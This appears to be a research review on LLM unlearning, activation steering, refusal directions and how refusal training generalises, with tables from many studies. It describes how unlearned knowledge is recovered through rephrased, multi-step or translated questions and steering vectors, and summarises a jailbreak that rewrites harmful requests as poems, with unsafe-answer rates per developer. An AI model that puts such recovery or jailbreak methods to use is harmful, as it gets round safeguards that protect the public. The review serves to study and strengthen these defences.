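Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts about 200 famous people and then asked for them in four forms. One was a plain question, and another was a sentence with a blank. The third was multiple choice, and the last was a question that the model had to answer letter by letter. The table shows the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

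| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| NPO | 24.5% | 36.1% | 57.5% | 35.1% |
| "I don't know" training | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% |
| ROCR | 13.1% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.3% |

Training the model to say "I don't know" cut the probability by 58% for plain questions, which look most like the training examples, but by less than 6% for multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO carried over well to sentences with a blank and badly to the last two forms. Ye and colleagues think this happens because these methods suppress the tokens that appear in training. If the forget set contains "1947", the model becomes less likely to write "1947", but the training doesn't directly lower the probability of "A" when option A is 1947.

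The multiple-choice results somewhat overstate how much knowledge survives unlearning, because a model that knew nothing would still guess some answers correctly. Whether a form of question is unusual depends on the calibration set. Multiple choice is the standard test in WMDP, but here it is the form furthest from the calibration set.

Large drops can also be misleading. On a second model, Mistral 7B, NPO cut the probability of correct letter-by-letter answers by 80% for facts it was meant to remove, but also by 72% for facts the model was supposed to keep, so most of the 80% drop must be general damage.

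### Questions that take several steps

A user can also reach a fact through other facts. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, asked for Stephen King as the author of *The Shining* (one step), as the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance (two steps), and as the author of the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel (three steps). They asked Llama 3.1 8B what it knew about each person before unlearning and built the questions from its answers. They then tested 12 methods on the celebrities in RWKU, a common unlearning benchmark. These are the shares of correct answers:

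| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| ULD (lowest average) | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| Task vectors (highest average) | 28.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of 12 methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

After unlearning, accuracy rose with the number of steps for all 12 methods, even though the unedited model scored lowest on the three-step questions. On average, unlearning removed about 80% of the correct one-step answers but only 60% of the correct three-step ones. Replacing a name in the middle of a two-step question with an alias, a much smaller change, raised accuracy by just 2.4 points.

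To look for a cause, Shah and colleagues translated the model's activations into words, layer by layer. For one-step questions, the answer mostly appeared in the middle layers. For two-step questions, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning may therefore disrupt the usual route to a fact while leaving a second one open. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and would need to block the second route to confirm it.

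### Questions in another language

Translating a question changes its wording but not the fact it asks for. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that forgetting partly carries over between similar languages, such as English and French, but that unlearning in one language does not guarantee forgetting in others. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting carried over more strongly to Hindi and Chinese when they were written in the Latin alphabet than in their own scripts.

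*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) provides a score for facts that a model can no longer give in one language but still can in languages outside the forget set, with zero meaning that no such facts remain. After unlearning with NPO, the score was 0.05 for facts inaccessible in English and between 0.06 and 0.20 for seven other starting languages, including Bengali, Hebrew and Tamil. Scores were higher still for facts that survived in another language within the forget set. Adding a language to the forget set therefore helps less than one might hope, although *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning* found that unlearning in several languages at once improved forgetting in the other languages.

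The most striking result, from *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), is only weak evidence that unlearning in English fails to reach other languages. After gradient ascent on English text, scores were 0.98 to 1.00 out of 1 in German, Russian, Chinese and Korean, but the English score was still 0.87, so there was little forgetting to carry over.

### Well-known and obscure facts

Whereas all these experiments vary the question, Krishnan and colleagues varied how often the facts appeared in training. Their results go against the idea that rare facts are the ones that survive unlearning. They trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, some of whom appeared ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn facts such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers.

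In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. When the model instead had to continue the start of a biography, its accuracy in filling in the employer was about 20 points higher for frequent people than for rare ones. With "I don't know" training, accuracy on these completions never fell below 98% for either group. Larger models stopped answering the questions but retained more of the biographies.

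The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, so it was possible to count how often each fact occurred there. The tests covered capitals, authors of books and a mixed set of Wikipedia facts. The frequent facts occurred at least 100 times as often as the rare ones and were consistently harder to unlearn. In some cases the model stopped answering paraphrased questions about a frequent fact, but its score on true-or-false questions about that fact stayed above 99% of the original level.

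So a well-known fact in an unusual form is more likely to survive than an obscure one, at least when both are in the forget set. Krishnan and colleagues put the rare facts they tested into the forget set, so their experiment does not test whether a developer who collects only well-known facts, the typical instances, would also remove obscure ones.

Shah and colleagues' method would also be hard to apply to dangerous knowledge, because it relies on the model's own descriptions of a subject. This works for Stephen King, but they note that models tend to give inconsistent answers about expert-level or rarely mentioned subjects, such as those in the WMDP benchmark.

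How closely a fact is connected to other facts may matter as well as how often it occurs, but it is unclear whether close connections make a fact easier or harder to unlearn. According to *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), strong connections protected facts from one unlearning method, while another method caused the most forgetting among the most connected facts.

### Hidden, never covered or worked out afresh

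A correct answer after unlearning can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

An unlearned model may still hold the knowledge and suppress it only when the wording is familiar. A good deal of evidence supports this. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn during unlearning to suppress the answer, while the neurons that carry it stay intact. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a steering vector extracted from the difference between a model's activations before and after unlearning restored much of the knowledge in several languages without retraining. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a decoder trained on each layer's activations showed that the layers still carried the answers. Li and colleagues' simpler probes had recovered almost nothing after unlearning with RMU, so the choice of probe probably matters.

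*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that such tests can put information into the model and then count it as something the model remembered. A decoder trained on the forgotten answers might do this. One experiment in *SHRED* (2026) largely avoids the problem by including a control. The researchers took Llama 3.2 1B models that had unlearned 400 questions and answers about invented authors, and retrained them on 40 of these. They did the same with a model that had never seen any of the 400. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control's score on the whole set rose by 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the researchers' own method, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. New information can explain only about 0.05 of each rise, so NPO and RMU had hidden much of what they seemed to remove.

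A second possibility is that the forget set never contained the knowledge. *SHRED* searched the WMDP forget sets for keywords from the correct answers and found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. Many matches were accidental. For example, a question about special characters in passwords matched the word "specially" in a text on phone memory. Only one of the five matches examined closely was genuine, and the paper estimates that the forget set contains the knowledge needed for 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches is a very small sample, but even the keyword search puts that share at no more than 46.1%.

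If a model still answers the other questions, the reason is that its unlearning never had the relevant examples, not that the questions were worded unusually. Their own method lowered the cybersecurity score by only about three to five points. RMU lowered it far more, which they attribute to a wider disruption of the model's reasoning about the subject. Li and colleagues' results support that reading, since RMU also seriously damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security. A method that removes dangerous knowledge beyond its forget set may also remove harmless knowledge.

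The model may also deduce the answer from facts it was meant to keep. Suppose unlearning removes the fact that Clara is Anna's mother, but leaves the facts that Bruno is Anna's father and that Clara is the mother of all Bruno's children. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the remaining facts imply the missing one, and deep if they do not. Deep unlearning has to remove some of the supporting facts too, preferably as few as possible. Losing a few facts from a family tree does little harm, but the facts that support a dangerous procedure may be ordinary chemistry with many legitimate uses.

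The multi-step questions don't cleanly separate these causes. A model that connects Jack Torrance to Stephen King may do so by way of *The Shining*, which would mean it still has the supposedly forgotten fact. Or it may have learned a direct link between the character and the author that the forget set didn't include.

### Methods that carry over to new wordings

Some methods generalise. ROCR, in the last row of Ye and colleagues' table, changes how the model represents the person instead of suppressing answers. It averages the activations for "Stephen King" over five sentences, then edits one layer so that those activations lead to someone else, such as Donald Trump. On Llama 3, it produced the lowest probability in all four forms and disturbed other facts less than the other methods did, but the multiple-choice figure fell only from 71.5% to 54.0%.

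*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 existing methods on rephrased questions, aliases, reversed questions ("Who is the father of Prince William?" for "Who is the son of Prince Charles?") and questions that build on the forgotten fact. The methods consistently generalised poorly. The paper's alternative, PerMU, also targets the subject of the question. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name and trains the model to lower the probability of the answers that the noise makes less likely. The paper reports improvements of up to 50% in unlearning and 44% in generalisation.

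Recent unlearning methods seem able to handle plain paraphrases, as the best erasure methods for image generators can. In *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), paraphrases written by GPT-4 did not extract the unlearned facts. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations only when a question resembles the forget set. On Llama 3.2 1B, its results were identical for original and paraphrased questions. Fitting it to a paraphrased forget set instead weakened it equally on both kinds of question.

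## Why does steering along one average direction miss part of a concept?

Some of the unlearning methods that worked best on new wordings redirect the model's activations instead of suppressing particular answers. Steering applies the same idea to behaviours such as toxicity, flattery or refusal. Most steering methods fit one direction to a whole concept by averaging over examples. That average can describe typical instances well but be almost unrelated to atypical ones.

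### Adding a direction and projecting it out

An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. If developers record the activation **h** at the same layer and position for *n*₁ examples with the concept and *n*₀ without it, the difference in means is

**v** = (1/*n*₁) Σ **h**(with the concept) − (1/*n*₀) Σ **h**(without it)

If the examples come in pairs, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same vector.

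Developers can then use **v** in two ways:

- *Adding* it, with a positive strength α to encourage the concept or a negative one to suppress it, moves every activation by the same α**v**, whatever the input was.
- *Projecting it out* uses the unit vector **u** = **v**/‖**v**‖, which points the same way as **v** but has length 1. The product **h** · **u** measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u** removes exactly that part. Anything perpendicular to **v** stays as it was.

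### An example with two clusters

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions and its harmless examples centre on (0, 0). Of the harmful examples, 90% are typical and sit at (4, 0), while 10% are atypical and sit at (0, 4). Both clusters are four units from the harmless centre, so the model's activations separate both kinds from harmless text equally well.

The average harmful activation is 0.9 · (4, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 4) = (3.6, 0.4). As the harmless average is zero, this is also the difference in means. Its length is 3.62, which makes **u** about (0.994, 0.110). The two interventions have these effects:

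| | Typical cluster | Atypical cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Extent along **u** | 3.98 | 0.44 |
| After projecting out **v** | (0.05, −0.44) | (−0.44, 3.95) |
| Distance from harmless centre | 0.44 (11% of original) | 3.98 (99%) |
| After subtracting **v** | (0.4, −0.4) | (−3.6, 3.6) |
| Distance from harmless centre | 0.57 (14%) | 5.09 (127%) |

Projecting out **v** removes most of what set the typical examples apart but barely changes the atypical ones. Subtracting **v** is worse because it moves the atypical examples further from the harmless centre. Yet the average harmful activation is now exactly (0, 0), so a developer who compares only averages would think the intervention had worked perfectly.

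A detector can use the same vector, with **h** · **u** as its score. If the developer puts the threshold halfway between the harmless centre and the typical cluster, at 1.99, the detector catches 90% of the harmful examples but none of the atypical ones, which score 0.44.

A threshold below 0.44 would catch every typical and atypical example, but only because the clusters in this example have no width. Suppose instead that the scores in each cluster are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At the original threshold, the detector catches 98% of typical examples and 6% of atypical ones, and flags 2% of harmless text. To catch half of the atypical examples, the developer would have to let it flag 33% of harmless text.

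Adding atypical examples to the calibration set helps detection more than projection. If half of the harmful examples were atypical, the difference in means would be (2, 2). All the harmful examples would then score 2.83 and the detector could catch them, but projecting out the vector would leave 71% of each cluster's distance, because removing two perpendicular clusters takes two directions.

The example assumes that the clusters are perpendicular and equally far from the harmless centre, and that the model's behaviour depends on that distance. The angle matters most. If it were 60 degrees instead of 90, the atypical examples would score 2.31 and the original detector would catch them, but 82% of their distance would still remain after the projection. So one direction may be enough to detect a concept but not to remove it. The example is also optimistic because its calibration set contains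 atypical examples in their true proportion, while a real set may contain none.

### When a single shift is enough

*Optimal transport* is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, use it to identify the assumptions behind difference-in-means steering. One distribution might be a model's activations on toxic text and the other its activations on neutral text. Steering then requires a map *T* that turns the first into the second with the smallest average squared movement.

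If both groups are Gaussian, meaning that they form the multidimensional version of a bell curve, the best map has a simple form:

*T*(**h**) = **m**₂ + **A**(**h** − **m**₁)

Here **m**₁ and **m**₂ are the averages of the two groups, and the matrix **A** reshapes the spread of the first group to match that of the second. The spread, or *covariance*, describes how widely the points vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. If both groups have the same covariance, **A** is the identity matrix and the map becomes *T*(**h**) = **h** + (**m**₂ − **m**₁), which is ordinary difference-in-means steering. If the covariances differ, this shift still lines up the averages, but it is no longer the best map.

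A single shift works for groups of any shape, Gaussian or not, as long as both groups have the same shape. It fails in the two-cluster example because the harmful group has two clumps and the harmless group has one, and a single shift can't turn two clumps into one.

This argument alone does not show that ordinary steering fails, because a developer who wants the model to stop writing toxic text doesn't need its activations to match those for neutral text in every respect. The mathematics shows when averaging loses information, but experiments are needed to test whether that loss affects behaviour. Abdullaev and colleagues also present plots of the activations coloured by cluster. These are weak evidence that the clusters are real, since the algorithm they used, k-means, divides any data into as many clusters as the user requests.

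### Several shifts instead of one

Their remedy resembles the use of several prototypes in image generators. It works as follows:

1. They sort the activations for the unwanted concept into *K* clusters with centres **a**₁, **a**₂ and so on, and sort the activations for the wanted one into *K* clusters with centres **b**₁, **b**₂ and so on.
2. They match the clusters by optimal transport, which favours pairs that are close together. The matching is soft, so one cluster can have several partners. The number *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of examples that the plan moves from cluster *i* to cluster *j*.
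3. Each pair has its own local shift, **b**ⱼ − **a**ᵢ.
4. For a new activation **h**, they take a weighted average of the local shifts and multiply it by a chosen strength. The weight of each shift is proportional to *P*ᵢⱼ · exp(−‖**h** − **a**ᵢ‖²/2σ²), so clusters near **h** count for more. The width σ controls how quickly their influence fades with distance.

The method can treat different kinds of toxicity differently, but its weights also depend on cluster size, through *P*ᵢⱼ, which could be a problem for rare kinds. In the two-cluster example, the typical cluster starts with nine times the weight of the atypical one. Abdullaev and colleagues set the width from the median squared distance to the centres. For an activation at (0, 4), that rule gives the typical cluster's shift at least 77% of the weight, and the activation moves slightly further from the harmless centre. A narrower width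 would solve the problem in this example. The real method uses more clusters in thousands of dimensions, so these numbers do not apply to it, but its weights also favour large clusters.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations from a model. They compared it with Linear-AcT, an earlier method that learns a single map for all inputs and can rescale activations as well as shift them. A language model judged the following shares of the continuations to be toxic:

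| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | Several local shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 6.1% | 5.0% |

The gain on Llama is substantial, but the gain on Gemma is smaller than the variation between runs. A separate toxicity classifier gave lower rates throughout but ranked the methods in the same order. The paper concludes that its method does not harm the models' general abilities, though its results show slight harm. On Llama, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 65.5% to 64.5%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, rose from 9.2 to 9.9. With Linear-AcT, accuracy fell by most of that amount, but perplexity rose less.

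These results show that several local shifts can work better than one global map. They do not show how much toxicity a plain difference in means would have missed, because the toxicity test did not include that method. They also do not separate common kinds of toxicity from rare ones, so the improvement could have come entirely from typical cases that the global map handled imprecisely.

A second method picks one local direction for each input instead of averaging several. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) clusters the activations of individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. It uses two to six clusters for each side of a concept, such as truthful and untruthful answers, and pairs clusters across the two sides so that the resulting directions agree as much as possible. In one version, each new activation is steered along the direction belonging to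 the nearest cluster centre. This rule gives large clusters no extra weight, so a rare kind of instance is more likely to get the right shift, provided that the calibration set contains enough examples of it to form a cluster.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I don't know" would otherwise look perfectly truthful. Across six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the method raised this score by an average of 9.9% over the best method that treats all inputs alike, and by up to 23.5%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a concept's activations occupy several separate regions. The result supports that view, but choosing among directions could also help if the activations formed one large, curved region.

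The best layer for steering may also differ between inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports such variation and describes a program trained to choose a layer for each input. A vector can therefore miss an input because its direction is wrong for that input or because the developer applied it at the wrong layer.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early tests of steering mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or its attitudes to risk. One set measures short-sightedness, for example by offering a choice between ten dollars now and a hundred in a week. For each set, they fitted a difference in means on some questions and tested it on others.

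They measured the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour, minus its raw score for the other answer. For each input, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line through the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. Every behaviour had some inputs with a negative slope, where adding the vector made the behaviour less likely. For several behaviours, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes.

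Part of the reason is the format of the answers rather than the concept. The vectors often worked better when the relevant answer was "A" than when it was "B", or the reverse, even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training data. "Yes" and "No" answers had a similar effect. These format effects explained much of the variation for some behaviours and little of it for others. Tan and colleagues suggest that a behaviour that is hard to steer may consist of several separate behaviours inside the model, which would be the two-cluster problem, but they didn't test this.

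Some behaviours seem harder to steer across models. When the researchers ranked behaviours by how well steering worked, the rankings for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B had a correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training data. This suggests much of the problem comes from the behaviours or the questions that represent them.

The same study also tested vectors on changed prompts, such as ones with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly easy to steer with the changed ones, with a correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors showed a weak tendency to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who usually want steering for situations where the model behaves unlike the examples they consider good.

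Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training examples that predict whether steering will work. He tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B, fitting each vector on 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Two properties of the training examples predicted both the size of the effect and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

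The first is how well the training pairs agree. Each pair gives a difference between the activation with the behaviour and the activation without it, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun measured how closely each difference matched the average using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The differences aligned well with the steering vector for the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, but for the six hardest they pointed in scattered directions, some close to perpendicular to it.

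The second is separation along the vector. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two averages and calculated

*d*′ = |mean with − mean without| / √[(variance with + variance without)/2]

A high *d*′ means the two groups hardly overlap. For behaviours that are hard to steer, the groups overlapped considerably, so a shift that aligned their averages left many individual activations on the wrong side.

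Both are useful warning signs for a behaviour as a whole, but here too an average can hide a small atypical group. In the two-cluster example, the cosine similarity with the vector is 0.99 for typical examples and 0.11 for atypical ones. The average is still high, at 0.91, so a developer would have to look at the lowest values to notice that one example in ten is barely aligned with the vector.

More examples of the same kind do not solve this. For most behaviours, a vector fitted on 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one fitted on 500, so the extra pairs barely changed the average. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for one behaviour could be nearly perpendicular, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average they worked about equally well and tended to fail on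 the same behaviours. He concludes that a single direction is too simple a description of some behaviours.

When Braun used other methods to draw a line through the activations, the line separated the two groups completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This does not show that the model has a clean direction for each behaviour that averaging fails to find, because Braun fitted the lines to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than points, a line that separates two groups almost always exists, whether or not the model uses it.

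Neither study sorted its questions by how typical they were, so we don't know whether atypical inputs account for more than their share of the failures. The studies do show that one average direction can fail on a large share of ordinary inputs, which is a more basic problem than failing on rare ones. Both used multiple-choice questions and models from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to free conversation or current models.

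### Does refusal have one direction?

Refusal is a good test case because models refuse requests for many different reasons. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. If so, a vector fitted to typical requests might also work for unusual ones, because the same direction would control refusal of both.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute this. Instead of averaging, they found directions by gradually adjusting a vector until it had the desired effects on refusal without changing ordinary answers. They then looked for regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone starts from a few perpendicular directions **b**₁, **b**₂, …, **b**ₙ and contains every combination λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ in which no λ is negative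 and at least one is positive. In a true refusal cone, every such combination controls refusal.

They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The effect became less reliable as they added dimensions, though larger Qwen models supported more dimensions.

Two perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. Removing one often weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately passed this test and still controlled refusal, although each additional direction had a smaller effect.

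This is good evidence that the difference in means is not the only direction that can control refusal, but it is weaker evidence about atypical requests. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and did not connect particular directions with particular kinds of request. The directions may therefore be different ways of controlling the same behaviour.

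Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted requests into 11 categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. These include hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice, as well as requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. Another category consists of harmless requests that sound harmful. For each category, the researchers calculated a difference in means from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 that did not.

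The directions clearly differed, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 on Gemma 2 9B and several pairs close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities. With only 32 examples on each side, some of the difference must be noise, but noise would not explain why related categories had more similar directions.

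The directions nevertheless had much the same effect when the researchers added them to the activations. They used 200 test requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. These are the ranges across all 11 directions:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92–100% | 93–100% |
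| Llama 3 8B | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen 7B | 50–97% | 47–100% |

Every direction except the one for incomplete requests made the models refuse nearly everything. The incomplete-request direction produced the lowest refusal rates on Llama and Qwen, and had practically no effect on Qwen. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob and found that the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm and illegality.

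When a model refuses almost everything, the refusal rates for two directions can differ only slightly, so similar rates near 100% are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers also tried lower steering strengths, where the directions for non-safety refusals took effect somewhat more gradually but followed the same overall pattern.

More importantly, adding a direction is easier than recognising or removing a concept. A strong enough push towards refusal works on any request, whereas projection and detection depend on the request because they use only the part of its activation that lies along the vector. The 11 directions can therefore have similar effects when added, even though each captures only part of the others. In the two-cluster example, most of the atypical cluster survived projection at a similarity of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). Similarly, the researchers found that the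 safety direction did not fully account for non-safety refusals in the models. After they removed it, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were people.

To find out why steering along different directions had such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break an activation down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small core of features was active across all kinds of refusal. More features, such as one for legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few categories. Different mixtures of the core features would explain why distinct directions have the same main effect. This seems the most convincing account so far, though it rests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the feature analysis covered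 only two of them.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) provides further evidence that the direction affects the style of a refusal. It compares harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", which Gemma 2 9B also declines. Adding the direction for harmful requests to the model's activations on questions about itself raised safety-related expressions from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size had no such effect. The model still refused, but now gave possible harm as its reason. The effect was much smaller in the opposite direction.

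Khindkar and Povarova also fitted a separate direction to each kind of refusal, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model. The two directions were about 75 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.25. The usual average direction had a similarity of 0.68 with the first and 0.24 with the second. These figures don't show that the average is a mixture of the two, which is how Khindkar and Povarova read it. They calculated the average from harmful requests alone, and it is no more similar to the second direction than the first direction is. The 0.68 may be more informative, since it means that two ways of fitting a direction to the same harmful requests gave clearly different results. This is unsurprising with only ten examples of each kind.

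Some recent evidence favours the simpler view. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the direction that marks a request as harmful with the one that marks it as refused. Their similarity was 76 to 97% of its ceiling, depending on the model, so a single line described most of the variation between requests. The paper calls this structure approximate, and Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B fitted it least well. This finding is compatible with Joad and colleagues' results, because harm and refusal can lie along nearly the same line for ordinary harmful requests while refusals for other reasons lie along different lines.

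What a single direction misses may also depend on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and reports that refusal depended on a fairly narrow sense of harm in two of them and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. A request that is wrong for some reason other than obvious harm, such as a betrayal of trust, might therefore lie close to the refusal direction in one model and far from it in another.

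## How far does refusal training carry over to unusual styles, tenses and languages?

Refusal training might handle unusual requests better than a single steering vector does, because it can change all of a model's weights. But the model still learns to refuse from examples, and the public collections are limited at least in language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were entirely in English.

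### Mismatched generalisation

Models learn language from an enormous range of text, including poems, court rulings and posts in minor languages, but they learn to refuse from a far smaller set of requests. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt identified this imbalance as one of two weaknesses behind *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They called it *mismatched generalisation*, meaning that a model's ability to understand requests extends further than its training to refuse them. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, a model can understand a reworded request well enough to answer it but fail to apply the safety behaviour that the plain version would trigger.

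The other weakness is *competing objectives*. A prompt can give the model a goal that conflicts with refusing, such as finishing a complicated task. Many jailbreaks exploit both weaknesses, which makes them poor tests of either. To isolate mismatched generalisation, researchers have to change only the form of a request.

Mismatched generalisation is a risk when a model understands a harmful request but doesn't refuse it. The model refuses requests that resemble its training examples, and it can't usefully answer requests it doesn't understand. The range between the two should widen as models get better at understanding unusual text, unless refusal training improves at the same pace.

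### Harmful requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models from nine developers. They sent each poem as a single message with no follow-up and used the models' default safety settings.

The researchers wrote 20 of the poems by hand, in English and Italian. The subjects were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem, and GPT-5 nano gave none. The 62% is hard to interpret because the results don't include a rate for the same 20 requests in prose. The results table also lists them as the "top 20" poems, so the researchers may have kept the most effective ones from a larger set.

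A larger experiment does have a prose baseline. It used 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of harm. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, turned all of them into verse, and the researchers tested both versions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% to 43.07%. These are the averages by developer:

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
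| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Qwen | 6.32% | 62.20% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

OpenAI's rate rose about fivefold, close to the average increase, and Anthropic's more than doubled, though both companies' models still had very low rates on verse. Qwen3-Max had the largest relative increase, from 2.93% to 55.44%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was the only one of the 25 models that did better on verse, and its rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%.

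Verse raised the rate for all 12 kinds of harm, by 25 percentage points for sexual content and by 45 for privacy violations, so the weakness is not confined to one subject. The overall increase of 35 points is larger than the 20 points MLCommons recorded with its own collection of jailbreaks, although MLCommons used a different judge.

Some models that rarely gave unsafe answers to the automatic verse did so far more often with the hand-written poems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 9.69% of the automatic verse and 45% of the hand-written poems. The rates for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, were 8.94% and 50%. The two sets covered different subjects, and only 20 poems were hand-written, but a low rate on one program's verse does not show that a model can handle verse in general.

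Within some families, smaller models were safer. The automatic verse succeeded 6.14% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 3.73% for GPT-5 mini and 1.47% for GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand metaphorical requests. The same failure seems to give image generators some protection. But Llama 4 Scout did worse than the larger Llama 4 Maverick, so size can't be the whole explanation.

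The paper's text does not match its tables in several places. According to the text, 13 models exceeded 70% on the hand-written poems, but the table shows 12. The text gives a range of 45 to 55% for the Claude models, while the table shows 10 to 45%. The text also describes the effect as universal, but the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicts this. The tables are probably right, since the rates for individual models average out to the stated totals.

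The study has other limits. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the automatically generated verse and was also one of the three AI judges and one of the 25 models under test. People labelled 600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the judges. The paper argues that its rates of unsafe answers are probably a lower bound, but it notes that AI judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, which would make the rates too high. The tests left out any separate filters a company might put around its model, so a finished product could be safer than the model alone.

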